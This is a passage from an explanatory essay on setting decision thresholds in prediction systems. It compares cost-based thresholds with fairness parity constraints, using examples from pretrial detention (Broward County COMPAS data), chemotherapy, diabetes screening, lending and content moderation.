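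One objection is that detention costs white defendants more, because on average they have better-paid jobs to lose. That would push the thresholds in the opposite direction. Huq replies that it is troubling to use existing inequality as a reason to discount harm to black people, that the ability to pay is a poor measure of welfare, and that poorer families have fewer resources to absorb the loss. He also accepts that different facts could reverse his conclusion. Some black politicians and police chiefs once believed that their communities needed tougher policing to survive. Huq writes that if they had been right, the threshold for black suspects should have been lower.

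Some of the facts needed to set the thresholds are missing. Huq says that existing risk tools do not measure the costs of detention and that collecting data on spillovers would be a massive task. The figures he cites concern incarceration in general, while the threshold depends on the harm done by one more detention. That harm may vary with the number of people already detained from the same neighbourhood, and if it does, no fixed ratio will be exactly right. Race is also a coarse guide to spillovers. If much of the harm falls on children, a court could ask whether the defendant has any, and Huq mentions socioeconomic position as another possible alternative to race. His case for unequal costs seems plausible for minor offences, but he does not yet provide a number that a court could use.

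### Errors that fall on different people

With chemotherapy, both kinds of error harm the patient, so choosing the best threshold for women benefits women as a group without taking anything from anyone else. Corbett-Davies and Goel think something similar often holds for whole communities. Most violent crime is committed by someone the victim knows, so a defendant's community gets most of the benefit of detention and also bears much of the harm. A borrower benefits from the loan but also pays the fees and has a damaged credit record after a default.

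In other cases the interests conflict, as publishers' and readers' do over spam. Bakalar and colleagues therefore give each pair of groups its own ratio, which is the cost to readers in group *b* of seeing spam from group *a*, divided by the cost to publishers in group *a* when the filter hides a legitimate post from readers in group *b*. Suppose the usual ratio is 0.1, which gives a threshold of 91%, but spam does three times as much harm to older readers because they lose more money to scams. Their ratio is then 0.3, which gives a threshold of 77%. A post with an 85% chance of being spam would appear only in younger readers' feeds.

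Setting a different threshold for each group of readers works only if the system can decide separately for each reader. When a platform deletes a bullying post, it deletes it for everyone, so a single cost ratio has to cover the harm to the target and to everyone else who would have seen the post. If the platform groups posts by author, the cost of a missed case is the harm that a group's posts do to other people, not the harm that the group suffers. If abuse does unusual damage to one group of targets, the platform should lower the threshold for posts aimed at them. Lowering it for authors who belong to the group that most often attacks them would remove more harmless posts by people who have attacked nobody.

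Valdrighi and colleagues use separate cost matrices for the bank and its applicants. In the simplest version, the applicants' matrix assigns a cost to every refusal and none to any loan, so considering only their interests would mean approving everyone. Including the immediate harm that defaulting does to borrowers, as Corbett-Davies and Goel do, would give applicants their own break-even point, which might differ from the bank's.

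When interests conflict, the cost ratio need not reflect objective harm. Bakalar and colleagues point out that cancer is objectively worse than getting wet, but an umbrella manufacturer may still focus on keeping people dry. A platform might likewise give extra weight to wrongful removals of women's posts. If that lowered the ratio for those posts from 3 to 2, their threshold would rise from 25% to 33%. The method allows such a choice, provided the people responsible for product and policy make it deliberately.

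### Three reasons for different cutoffs

Suppose a system acts at a score of 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in another. The difference could have any of three explanations.

In the unequal-costs explanation, the decision maker believes that missed cases are worse, or false alarms less bad, in the group with the lower cutoff. The implied thresholds differ because the cost ratios differ. Of the three explanations, only this one is based on a judgement about harm.

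When a score is miscalibrated, the same score can mean different risks in two groups, even if the ratio of the two costs is the same in both. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) give an example in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. In Broward County, Florida, the COMPAS risk score took no account of sex. About 55% of women who scored 7 out of 10 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with that score. Women with a 7 were about as likely to reoffend as men with a 5, and this two-point gap held across the scale. A court that detained everyone who scored 7 or more would detain some women while releasing men who were just as risky. Cutoffs of 7 for women and 5 for men would apply roughly the same standard to both.

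Under a parity constraint, the decision maker moves a cutoff until some rate is equal across groups. In the simulation from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, lowering group B's cutoff to 0.30 brings its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with group A's, and its false negative rate to 26.6%. Because the scores are calibrated, group B now faces intervention at a lower actual risk, although nobody has claimed that errors do different harm in that group.

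When groups have different cutoffs, measuring the share of positive cases among people who score at each group's cutoff helps to identify the reason. If the shares are equal, the different cutoffs are correcting a miscalibrated score. If the shares differ, the cause may be unequal costs, a parity constraint or an uncorrected fault in the scores. To tell which, one has to know how the decision maker chose the cutoffs.

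### Setting the thresholds

For a decision maker who accepts the aim of minimising total cost, the procedure is:

1. Set *c* for each group, by comparing the extra harm of a miss with the extra harm of a false alarm.
2. Calibrate the scores within each group.
3. Act on every case with a calibrated score of at least 1/(1 + *c*).
4. Check the result on held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in training or calibration.

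It is best to settle the ratios before looking at the groups' error rates. Otherwise, analysts may be tempted to adjust a ratio until the rates look acceptable, which replaces a judgement about harm with an undeclared parity constraint.

Calibrating on everyone together can leave the probabilities wrong for some groups. Platt scaling, a common method, fits one S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities, so people with the same raw score get the same probability whatever their group. One remedy is to fit a separate curve for each group. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which Meta uses on hundreds of models. The user names the features that matter, such as age and country, without having to define the groups. An algorithm then trains a set of decision trees on those features and the original score to find combinations where the score is too high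 or too low, and corrects it. Correcting the score for one combination can make it less accurate for another, so the algorithm repeats the process until the predictions stop improving on held-out data. If even the first round makes them worse, it keeps the original score.

In live tests on 27 Meta models, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24. On another internal platform with more than 120 models, it reduced overall calibration error for 86% of them. These results are encouraging, but they measure performance over all cases, while a threshold depends on calibration near the cutoff in each group. A company may also hesitate to use sensitive characteristics for recalibration. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues say that LinkedIn first looks for remedies such as better training data, and uses demographic information to recalibrate a model only as a last resort.

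For the check, the decision maker can calculate the average cost per case, (FP + *c* × FN)/*N*, separately for each group, using that group's own ratio *c*. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same calculation, without dividing cases by group, for a system that decides whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal sequence of offers or route it elsewhere. It reports the average cost on a set of test organs for seven ratios from 0.1 to 9, which were specified in advance so that nobody could later choose one that made the system look better. Its main results use a ratio of 0.5, which puts the threshold at two thirds.

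The alternative is to skip the formula and search for the cheapest cutoff directly, by calculating FP + *c* × FN at every possible cutoff. For the chemotherapy patients, the totals are:

| Who receives chemotherapy | Women, *c* = 4 | Women, *c* = 6 | Men, *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36 | 54 | 28 |
| Only the 50% category | 21 | 29 | 19 |
| 25% and above | **19** | 23 | **18** |
| 17% and above | 20 | **22** | 20 |
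| Everybody | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The lowest total in each column, in bold, matches the formula's answer. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports similar agreement for a system that sorts security alerts. When a missed attack is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the formula gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. For both of the paper's models with calibrated scores, cost was lowest close to that threshold.

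A direct search needs scores that rise with risk, but they do not have to be calibrated. However, it has to be repeated whenever the cost ratio changes, and its result can reflect chance, especially in a small group. The lowest-cost policy for men costs only 1 and 2 points less than the policies on either side of it. If just one of the ten healthy men in the 17% category had had cancer, the lowest-cost policy would have been to treat the whole category. Running both methods is therefore useful. If two groups have the same cost ratio and the search still finds clearly different cutoffs for them, either the scores are miscalibrated in at least one group or the sample is too small to trust.

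## Thresholds set by parity constraints

Under a parity constraint, the decision maker first chooses a rate that must be equal in every group, such as the false negative rate, and then looks for cutoffs that equalise it. Many sets of cutoffs can satisfy the same constraint. For example, a court could equalise detention rates by detaining nobody or everybody. The decision maker therefore still needs to weigh the costs of missed cases and false alarms to choose among these sets, and the natural choice is the one with the lowest total cost.

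### The 2017 theorem

Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out what the cheapest rule looks like, using pretrial detention as their example. They gave every detention the same cost and every violent crime prevented the same value, so detaining someone is worthwhile when the person's risk *p* is above a fixed level *t*, the first divided by the second. The total utility of a rule is the sum of *p* − *t* over everyone detained. They also assumed that risk varies continuously within each group, so that a threshold can pick out any desired share of it. They proved that the best rule takes these forms:

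- With no constraint, the court detains everyone whose risk is at least *t*, whatever their group.
- Under demographic parity, each group has its own threshold.
- Under equal false positive rates, each group again has its own threshold, generally at a different level from the one for demographic parity.
- If detention rates must be equal only among people with the same number of prior convictions, or some other trait that the court considers legitimate, the threshold depends on both the group and the trait.

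The first result follows because each detention adds *p* − *t* to the total, whoever the defendant is. For the second, suppose the court must detain 30% of each group. It prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest 30% of each, and the risk threshold for detention then differs from group to group.

When false positive rates must be equal across groups, the best rule still applies a risk threshold within each group. Suppose a rule meets this constraint but, in one group, detains some people with a 10% risk of committing a violent crime while releasing others with a 50% risk. The court could release 50 of the lower-risk people and detain 90 of the higher-risk people. On average, 45 people in each set would have committed no violent crime, so the false positive rate would not change. The court would detain 40 more people and prevent 40 more crimes, because it would prevent 45 by the higher-risk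 people and fail to prevent 5 by the lower-risk people. This is an improvement because preventing a crime does more good than a detention does harm. The same kind of swap improves any rule that does not apply a threshold within each group.

The group thresholds could coincide by chance, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues think an exact match is unlikely in practice. The conflict does not depend on different base rates, unlike the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem about calibrated scores. If two groups have the same average risk but one has more people at the top of the range, a single threshold will still lead to more detentions and more false positives in that group. Relaxing the constraint restores the single threshold only if the permitted gap is so wide that a single threshold already meets the constraint.

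### Broward County

The theorem establishes that requiring parity causes a loss, but not how large the loss is. To measure it, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward County, Florida, records that ProPublica had compiled for its investigation of COMPAS. Their sample was 3,377 black and white defendants who had either been rearrested for a violent crime within two years or spent two years at liberty without such an arrest. Because COMPAS gives only whole numbers from 1 to 10 and its makers had not fitted it to the county, they trained their own model, using every available feature except race. Every decision rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

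| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates at the same number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The increases are relative, so if released defendants committed 100 violent crimes under the single threshold, they would commit about 109 under demographic parity. The single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people not rearrested for violence, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

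These historical figures come from one county and use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. If police there arrested black residents more readily for the same conduct, the model overstated their risk, and the table may overstate the losses from imposing parity.

Corbett-Davies and Goel used the same records to show how far parity constraints move the thresholds. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the single threshold is 25%. Equal false positive rates then require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants, while demographic parity requires 16% and 31%. (The 2018 text assigns these figures to the wrong groups, which contradicts its own conclusion that white defendants face too strict a threshold.) At 17%, the court detains nearly six white defendants to prevent one violent crime, compared with about three black defendants at 31%. If violent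 crime mostly harms people in the offender's own community, both communities are worse off, because the court detains white defendants whose risk does not justify it and exposes black neighbourhoods to crime by releasing black defendants whose risk does.

### Parity as a surcharge

A short derivation shows why parity constraints have this effect. Suppose two groups have *P* and *Q* positive cases, and the first has the higher false negative rate. The decision maker wants the lowest total cost for which the gap FN₁/*P* − FN₂/*Q* is zero. The standard method, due to Lagrange, is to put a price *k* on the gap and add it to the cost:

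FP₁ + FP₂ + *c* × (FN₁ + FN₂) + *k* × (FN₁/*P* − FN₂/*Q*).

Collecting the terms for each group gives

FP₁ + (*c* + *k*/*P*) × FN₁ + FP₂ + (*c* − *k*/*Q*) × FN₂.

This is the ordinary cost formula with two different cost ratios, so the thresholds are

1/(1 + *c* + *k*/*P*) in the first group and 1/(1 + *c* − *k*/*Q*) in the second.

The constraint therefore has the effect of increasing the weight on every miss in the first group and reducing it in the second. The change per miss is larger when the group has fewer positive cases, because each one then moves the rate further. Usually nobody chooses *k*. It takes whatever value closes the gap, which depends on how the scores are spread in both groups.

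In the bullying example, where a miss is three times as bad as a wrongful removal, a cutoff of 0.2 minimized total cost for both groups of authors. It gives false negative rates of 10% for group A and 28% for group B. Setting *k* = 400 adds 400/250 = 1.6 to group B's cost ratio and subtracts 400/400 = 1 from group A's. Group B's ratio becomes 4.6 and its threshold 18%, while group A's ratio becomes 2 and its threshold 33%. Group A's posts that score 0.3 now stay up, which raises its false negative rate to 25%, but the same group B posts are removed as before. The gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 3, and the total cost rises from 690 to 730. Bakalar and colleagues object that this treats bullying as less important when it comes from the group that does more of it.

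Other parity constraints place the surcharge elsewhere. In the table, *H* is the number of negative cases in the group with the surcharge, and *N* is that group's total number of cases. For the other group, *k* has the opposite sign, and *H* and *N* are that group's counts.

| Constraint | What carries the surcharge | Threshold in the group that pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false negative rates | Each miss | 1/(1 + *c* + *k*/*P*) |
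| Equal false positive rates | Each false alarm | (1 + *k*/*H*)/(1 + *c* + *k*/*H*) |
| Demographic parity | Each intervention, right or wrong | (1 + *k*/*N*)/(1 + *c*) |

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derived the demographic parity thresholds for a decision maker who weighs both errors equally. Each group's threshold is 50% plus or minus a shift that is inversely proportional to the group's size. If one group is four times as large as the other, the smaller group's threshold moves four times as far, because changing decisions in a smaller group reduces overall accuracy less. The user can also set the largest acceptable gap in selection rates, and the thresholds stay at 50% if the gap is already smaller than that.

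The successor to that work, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024), gives three ways to reach parity: resampling the training data, moving the thresholds after training, or training the model with different error costs for each group. In the third method, the user explicitly enters the extra error cost that parity imposes.

Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, weight missed cases and false alarms differently and allow for several sensitive traits at once. Two sexes and two races, for example, make four groups, each with its own adjustment for parity. If the system knows which group a person belongs to, the result is again one threshold per group. If it doesn't, the threshold depends on the estimated chance that someone with the person's characteristics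 belongs to each group, so a person may face a stricter standard merely for resembling the members of a group.

### Equal rates applied to patients

At the doctor's threshold of 20% in the chemotherapy example, two of the nine cancers in women and three of the seven in men go untreated. One way to bring these rates together is to treat fewer women and leave the men's treatment unchanged. If the eight women in the 25% category go without chemotherapy, four of the nine cancers in women are missed, a rate of 44%, close to the men's 43%. The women's cost rises from 19 to 21 because the two additional missed cancers outweigh the six unnecessary courses of chemotherapy avoided.

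Treating more men equalises the rates at a lower expected cost. Treating all twelve men in the 17% category would cut the men's false negative rate to 14%, well below the women's 22%, so exact equality requires a lottery that gives each of the twelve a 72% chance of chemotherapy. This raises the men's expected cost from 18 to 19.4. Here *k* = 7, which adds 1 to the men's cost ratio and lowers their threshold to 1/6, exactly the risk in that category. Men with cancer do better under the lottery, but by the doctor's own cost ratio the harm to healthy men outweighs this gain.

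Real survey data show the same pattern. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) studied screening for type 2 diabetes in the United States. They estimated each person's risk from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, using four rounds of a national health survey from 2011 to 2018 that covered about 18,000 people aged 18 to 70. Scores that left out race were too low for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and too high for White patients. Earlier research suggested that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. Applying that threshold to everyone would miss 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes.

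Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then found thresholds that would bring both groups' false negative rates to 0.7%, and others that would screen the riskiest 85% of each group. Since the risks are calibrated, (1 − *t*)/*t* gives the cost ratio that each threshold implies:

| Rule | Threshold, White patients | Implied ratio | Threshold, Asian patients | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | 1.5% | 66 | 1.5% | 66 |
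| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 110 | 2.5% | 39 |
| Equal screening rates | about 1% | 99 | about 2.5% | 39 |

Under equal false negative rates, a missed case of diabetes counts almost three times as much in a White patient as in an Asian one, which seems hard to defend as a judgement about harm. The loss to any one patient is small. If a missed case counts 66 times as much as an unnecessary test, screening a White patient whose risk is 1% causes an expected loss about a third as large as that from an unnecessary test, and so does failing to screen an Asian patient whose risk is 2%. But these losses bring no benefit, because the United States could screen every adult if that were medically advisable, so testing one patient does not take a test from another.

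Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proved that such losses can occur in both groups at once. They rewrote the usual training problem as one of maximising welfare, with implied weights on individuals and groups, and tracked each group's welfare as the permitted gap between the groups narrowed. Over some ranges a narrower gap helps, over others it makes no difference, and over others it leaves both groups worse off. As *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) explains, Hu and Chen total each group's welfare separately, so the finding does not depend on giving one group more weight than the other. A decision maker who always prefers the smaller gap can therefore choose an outcome that is worse for both groups, though the proof does not establish how often this happens.

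### What moves an error rate

Equalising error rates can do harm because cases far from the threshold can greatly change an error rate even when the standard at the threshold stays the same. This problem is called infra-marginality.

In Broward County, the model predicted about equally well for black and white defendants, even though black defendants had a higher false positive rate. Given a random person later rearrested for violence and a random person who was not, the model scored the first higher 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% of the time among white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants less accurate by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the group's average score. With the threshold fixed at 25%, the false positive rate fell because the average was below the threshold. It matched the white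 rate when the 76% had dropped to 57%, barely better than a coin toss. By then, chance rather than risk determined which few black defendants were still detained.

A group's false positive rate can also fall while its situation gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging minor drug offences that mostly involve black residents. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so the court releases them all. Including them enlarges the denominator of the false positive rate for black defendants, so the rate falls.

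Bakalar and colleagues make a similar point about posts such as "Happy birthday!", which no moderation system would remove. If group A's sample also contained 400 birthday greetings, its false positive rate at a cutoff of 0.5 would fall from 17% to 10%, even though the platform would be making the same mistakes. A group could appear to suffer less from wrongful removals because its members send more greetings.

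Bakalar and colleagues add that abusers could exploit the rule. Suppose the platform has roughly equalised false negative rates with a cutoff of 0.5 for group A and 0.2 for group B. Abusers in group A then post 600 blatant insults, and the system catches them all. It now misses 100 of group A's 1,000 bullying posts, so the group's false negative rate drops from 25% to 10%. To bring that rate back towards group B's 28%, the platform has to raise group A's cutoff to 0.7, which leaves another 120 bullying posts up. This is a thought experiment, and they do not report such an attack. The abusers would have to know which rate the platform was equalising, and posting so many insults could get their accounts banned.

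### The case for equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalised odds, argued that requiring equal error rates gives decision-makers a reason to collect better data. When a model predicts badly for a minority, members of that minority usually suffer, for example because a bank turns down people who would have repaid. If the bank must equalise error rates, poor predictions for any group also limit how much it can earn from the others, so the bank itself loses money by predicting badly.

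Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that false positive rates would differ even with excellent data, unless prediction were perfect, and that a court could equalise them by making its predictions worse. This is a good objection to a rule that equalises only the false positive rate, but a weaker one to equalised odds. Making predictions worse for black defendants means releasing more of those who go on to reoffend. That raises their false negative rate as it lowers their false positive rate, so it would not help a court that had to match both.

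Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. A difference in these ratios is not itself unfair, but it is an important reason to suspect unfairness. In the chemotherapy example, there are 11 false positives to 2 false negatives among women, and 6 to 3 among men. On investigation, one would find that the doctor applies the same cost ratio to both sexes and that the difference comes from how risk is distributed. In another system, one might find a careless judgement about costs, or bad data. Hellman's argument supports measuring error rates and is compatible with setting thresholds by cost.

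A third defence is that the base rates may be unreliable. In the Broward data, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white ones were rearrested for a violent offence, and the cost method takes such figures as given once the scores are calibrated to them. Mayson, a law professor, argues that some kinds of risk may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, in which case they cannot justify coercion by the state. If arrests exaggerate the risk of black defendants, a higher score cutoff for them might amount to the same threshold of actual crime. However, a parity constraint moves the cutoffs by whatever amount closes the gap, and that amount need not be related to the size of the distortion. Mayson does not recommend parity as a remedy. Where the state can assess risk reliably, Mayson wants it to respond with support rather than restraint whenever possible.

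Philosophers have asked whether unequal error rates are unfair at all. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equality of false positive rates is not a measure of fairness, and observes that people who speak of a tradeoff between it and calibration assume that both matter. Brian Hedden reached a broader conclusion with an example in which each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50%. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm's predictions don't depend on who holds the coin.

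Hedden then divides the people between two rooms. In the first, ten people have coins with a 60% chance of heads and ten have coins with a 10% chance. In the second, the chances are 90% for ten people and 10% for the other ten. On average, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 4 of the 13 people whose coins land tails in the first room, or 31%, and for 1 of 10 in the second, or 10%. If the algorithm is still fair, fairness cannot require equal false positive rates. Hedden extends the argument to most of the other statistical criteria.

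A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that these criteria are not necessary for every system but denies that the coin example applies to most automated systems now in use. One clear difference is that the chance marked on a coin is a fact about that coin, while a defendant's risk score depends on which facts the designers chose to collect. If they recorded the facts that distinguish safe from dangerous white defendants but not those that distinguish safe from dangerous black defendants, safe black defendants would have a complaint that coin holders do not have.

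Loi, Herlitz and Heidari argue that a rule is unfair if people who are equal in the respects that justify unequal outcomes have different statistical prospects of benefit or harm depending on their race, sex or other morally arbitrary traits. This helps to locate the disagreement, because whether the doctor's rule is fair depends on which respects those are. If a patient's claim to treatment depends on having cancer, the rule is unfair to men, because a man with cancer has a 57% chance of receiving chemotherapy and a woman with cancer has a 78% chance. If it depends on the risk that the doctor can see, the rule is fair, because men and women at the same risk have identical prospects.

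The second view seems better suited to medicine, where the doctor has to act before anyone knows who has cancer and both errors harm the patient. The first view is more persuasive in criminal justice, where many people believe that someone who would not have offended has a right to be free, however high their estimated risk. But even there, a court can equalise false positive rates by detaining more harmless people from the group with the lower rate, without releasing anyone who had a right to be free.

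### Recent methods and uses

Some methods of achieving parity do not rely on thresholds alone. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, study a strict form of equal precision, which requires the share of positive cases to match across groups both among the cases the system flags and among those it leaves alone. A single threshold generally fails this test, even when scores are perfectly calibrated within each group. Their method finds every pair of shares that some rule could achieve in each group, keeps the pairs achievable in both, and picks the best. Achieving that pair may involve drawing lots, so two people from the same group with the same score can receive different decisions.

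Researchers have also set group thresholds for groups that have little to do with race or sex. In *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection*, Jung, Fuertes Panizo and colleagues (2025) applied them to detectors that estimate whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. The distribution of the detectors' scores varied with text length and writing style. Jung and colleagues divided texts into 15 groups, by three lengths and five personality types that another model inferred from the style. They then adjusted each group's threshold step by step from 0.5, aiming for high accuracy and F1 and stopping once the groups' rates were close enough. They learned the thresholds from one detector's scores and tested them on four detectors and three collections of text.

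Compared with a fixed threshold of 0.5, F1 rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points and accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Jung and colleagues measured fairness by the largest difference between groups in the average of the two error rates. They report that this gap narrowed by 1.8 points for writing style and widened by 1.6 points for length, but the detailed results in their paper show that it narrowed for length and widened for style. The style gap widened mainly because it jumped from 31 to 68 points for one detector on one collection. It shrank on every collection for the detector used to set the thresholds and for the one most like it.

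Parity may be the wrong remedy here. If a score of 0.5 means something different for short and long texts, the scores are miscalibrated, and recalibrating them for each kind of text would address the problem directly. Accuracy and F1 also give no extra weight to false positives, which can mean accusing an honest student of cheating. On one collection, the detector used to set the thresholds flagged 99% of the human-written texts both before and after the adjustment.

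The case for parity is stronger in lending. *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, an interactive guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compares applicants from low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods with everyone else. Here a positive is a desirable outcome, an applicant who would repay. Under any single credit-score cutoff, a smaller share of creditworthy applicants receive loans in poorer areas than elsewhere. Lowering the cutoff for those areas can equalise the shares, but more borrowers there will default.

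The guide assumes that a lender needs four good loans to make up for one default, so lending breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. Suppose a lower cutoff leads to 100 extra loans to people with a 75% chance of repaying. The lender would need 100 good loans to cover the 25 defaults and has only 75. The lender's loss allows 75 people who will repay to get credit they would otherwise have been refused, whereas leaving the women untreated in the chemotherapy example helped nobody. The other 25 borrowers face debt collectors, possibly a court case, and a lower credit score that makes it harder to borrow again. A comparison of how many creditworthy applicants receive loans does not count those 25.

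## Inferring the cost ratio from a system already in use

Many organisations never choose a cost ratio. Bakalar and colleagues observe that real systems often arrive at their decisions through rules of thumb, inertia and possibly mistakes. An analyst can still work out which trade-off such a system makes by reversing the calculation. A cost ratio of *c* calls for a threshold of 1/(1 + *c*), so a decision maker who acts on everyone with a probability of at least *p* behaves as if

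*c* = (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The right-hand side is the number of negative cases per positive case among those exactly at the cutoff. If a quarter of the posts at a platform's cutoff are bullying, the platform removes three harmless posts there for every bullying post, and the ratio is 3.

Bakalar and colleagues apply this to their chemotherapy example, supposing that the doctor treats women in the two riskiest categories and men in the three riskiest. In the lowest-risk category of women the doctor treats, 25% have cancer, which implies a ratio of 3. In the corresponding category of men, 2 in 12 do (the paper gives this as 16%), which implies a ratio of about 5. The doctor is acting as if a missed cancer were worse in a man, or unnecessary chemotherapy worse in a woman. That is fine if the doctor, on reflection, believes one of these is true. Otherwise the doctor has made a mistake, such as consistently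 overestimating men's risk.

With so few categories, the doctor's choices are consistent with a range of ratios. Treating women at 25% but not at 17% is right for any ratio from 3 to 5, and treating men at 17% but not at 10% is right for any ratio from 5 to 9. The ranges overlap only at 5, where it would make no difference whether the doctor treated anyone in the 17% category. Finer scores narrow the ranges, but when *p* is low, a small error in it still changes the implied ratio a lot. An estimate of 2% implies a ratio of 49, and an estimate of 3% implies a ratio of 32.

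### Prevalence at the threshold

If a score is calibrated within each group, *p*, the share of cases at the cutoff that are positive, equals the cutoff. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate *p* from labelled cases, and hardly any of them will score exactly at the cutoff. Using the share of positives in a window around the cutoff gives too low an estimate in content moderation. Bullying is rare, so low scores are much more common than high ones, and most posts in the window come from its lower end, where a smaller share are bullying.

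Suppose the cutoff is 0.5, and the window contains 600 posts that score 0.4, 300 that score 0.5 and 150 that score 0.6. If the scores are calibrated, 480 of these 1,050 posts are bullying. The average rate across the window is therefore 46%, which implies a cost ratio of 1.2, but the true rate at the cutoff is 50% and the true ratio is 1. The average would be correct for a group whose posts were spread evenly across the window. An analyst who compared the two groups would therefore find a difference in priorities that did not exist.

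Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a straight line through the labels in the window, with the score on the horizontal axis and the label on the vertical axis (1 for bullying, 0 for harmless). Posts at the cutoff get full weight, posts halfway to the edge of the window get 67%, and posts at the edge get none. Their estimate is the height of the line at the cutoff, which they call the prevalence at the threshold. The slope of the line accounts for bullying being rarer at lower scores, so a surplus of low-scoring posts no longer pulls the estimate down. In the example, the line runs through 40%, 50% and 60% and gives the correct answer however many posts there are at each score.

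A statistically significant difference in the cost ratio between groups means that the system gives more weight to errors affecting one of them. If 25% of group A's posts at the threshold are bullying and 40% of group B's are, the ratios are 3 and 1.5, so the platform is treating a missed bullying post from group B as half as serious, relative to a wrongful removal, as one from group A. To measure these percentages, the platform needs labels for posts on both sides of the cutoff, including ones it removed, and the labels may be biased.

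### Reviewers who give no score

A human reviewer who marks posts as bullying or harmless does not produce a score, so there is no cutoff around which to fit a line. Bakalar and colleagues instead use signal detection theory, a model of human judgement. Under this model, a reviewer mentally weighs the evidence that a post breaks the rules to reach a single number, the signal, and reports the post if the signal exceeds a personal threshold, the criterion.

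Signals from harmless posts follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Signals from violating posts follow a second curve of the same width, centred on *d*′ ("dee-prime"). This distance, the separation, is large when violating posts are easy to recognise. If the criterion is *t*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*, then

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

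false negative rate = Φ(*t* − *d*′).

The platform has an expert judge a sample of the same posts and treats the expert's answers as the truth. This gives both error rates, from which the analyst can recover the two unknowns:

*t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

*d*′ = *t* − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate).

The criterion is a point on the scale of signals and not yet a probability. To find the cost ratio, the analyst needs the number of harmless posts for each violating post among those whose signal is exactly *t*. That is the overall number of harmless posts per violating post, multiplied by the height of the harmless curve at *t* relative to the violating one. With *b* as the base rate,

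*c* = [(1 − *b*)/*b*] × exp(*d*′²/2 − *td*′).

Suppose reviewers have a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 30% for each of two groups, but 10% of the first group's posts break the rules, compared with 30% of the second group's. Then *t* is 1.64, *d*′ is 2.17 and the exponential term is 0.30 for both groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 30% |
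| Wrongful removals per 1,000 posts | 45 | 35 |
| Missed violations per 1,000 posts | 30 | 90 |
| Implied threshold | 27% | 59% |
| Implied cost ratio | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The reviewers treat a missed violation as 2.7 times as bad as a wrongful removal in the first group, but as less bad than a wrongful removal in the second. These ratios differ almost fourfold even though the two groups have equal error rates. To apply a ratio of 2.7 to both groups, the reviewers would have to remove the second group's posts much more readily, which would give that group a false positive rate of about 15% and a false negative rate of about 13%.

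The formula is only as accurate as the two curves. Bakalar and colleagues warn that it gives wrong answers when posts fall into three clusters, obviously harmless, obviously violating and ambiguous. In an invented example, a reviewer sees 100 ambiguous posts from each group, removes the 50 that have a 60% chance of breaking the rules, and leaves up the 50 that have a 40% chance. The reviewer judges every obvious post correctly. These choices are right for any cost ratio from 0.67 to 1.5 and are identical for both groups. If the first group also has 450 obviously harmless and 450 obviously violating posts, the formula gives a ratio of 1.0. If the second has 880 obviously harmless and 20 obviously violating posts, the formula gives 2.0, which is outside that range. The obvious posts alone cause the difference, even though the method was meant to avoid their influence on error rates.

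Emma Pierson and colleagues had tried to handle such cases by letting the base rate and the separation vary with the circumstances of each decision, which requires a much more complex calculation. Bakalar and colleagues chose the simple version so they could use it for many labelling tasks. They also point out that it cannot identify the bias of reviewers who don't care about a group and so rush through its posts, making more errors of both kinds. Their errors reduce the separation without necessarily changing the cost ratio, and a low separation could equally mean that the group's posts are hard to judge.

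### Outcome tests and police searches

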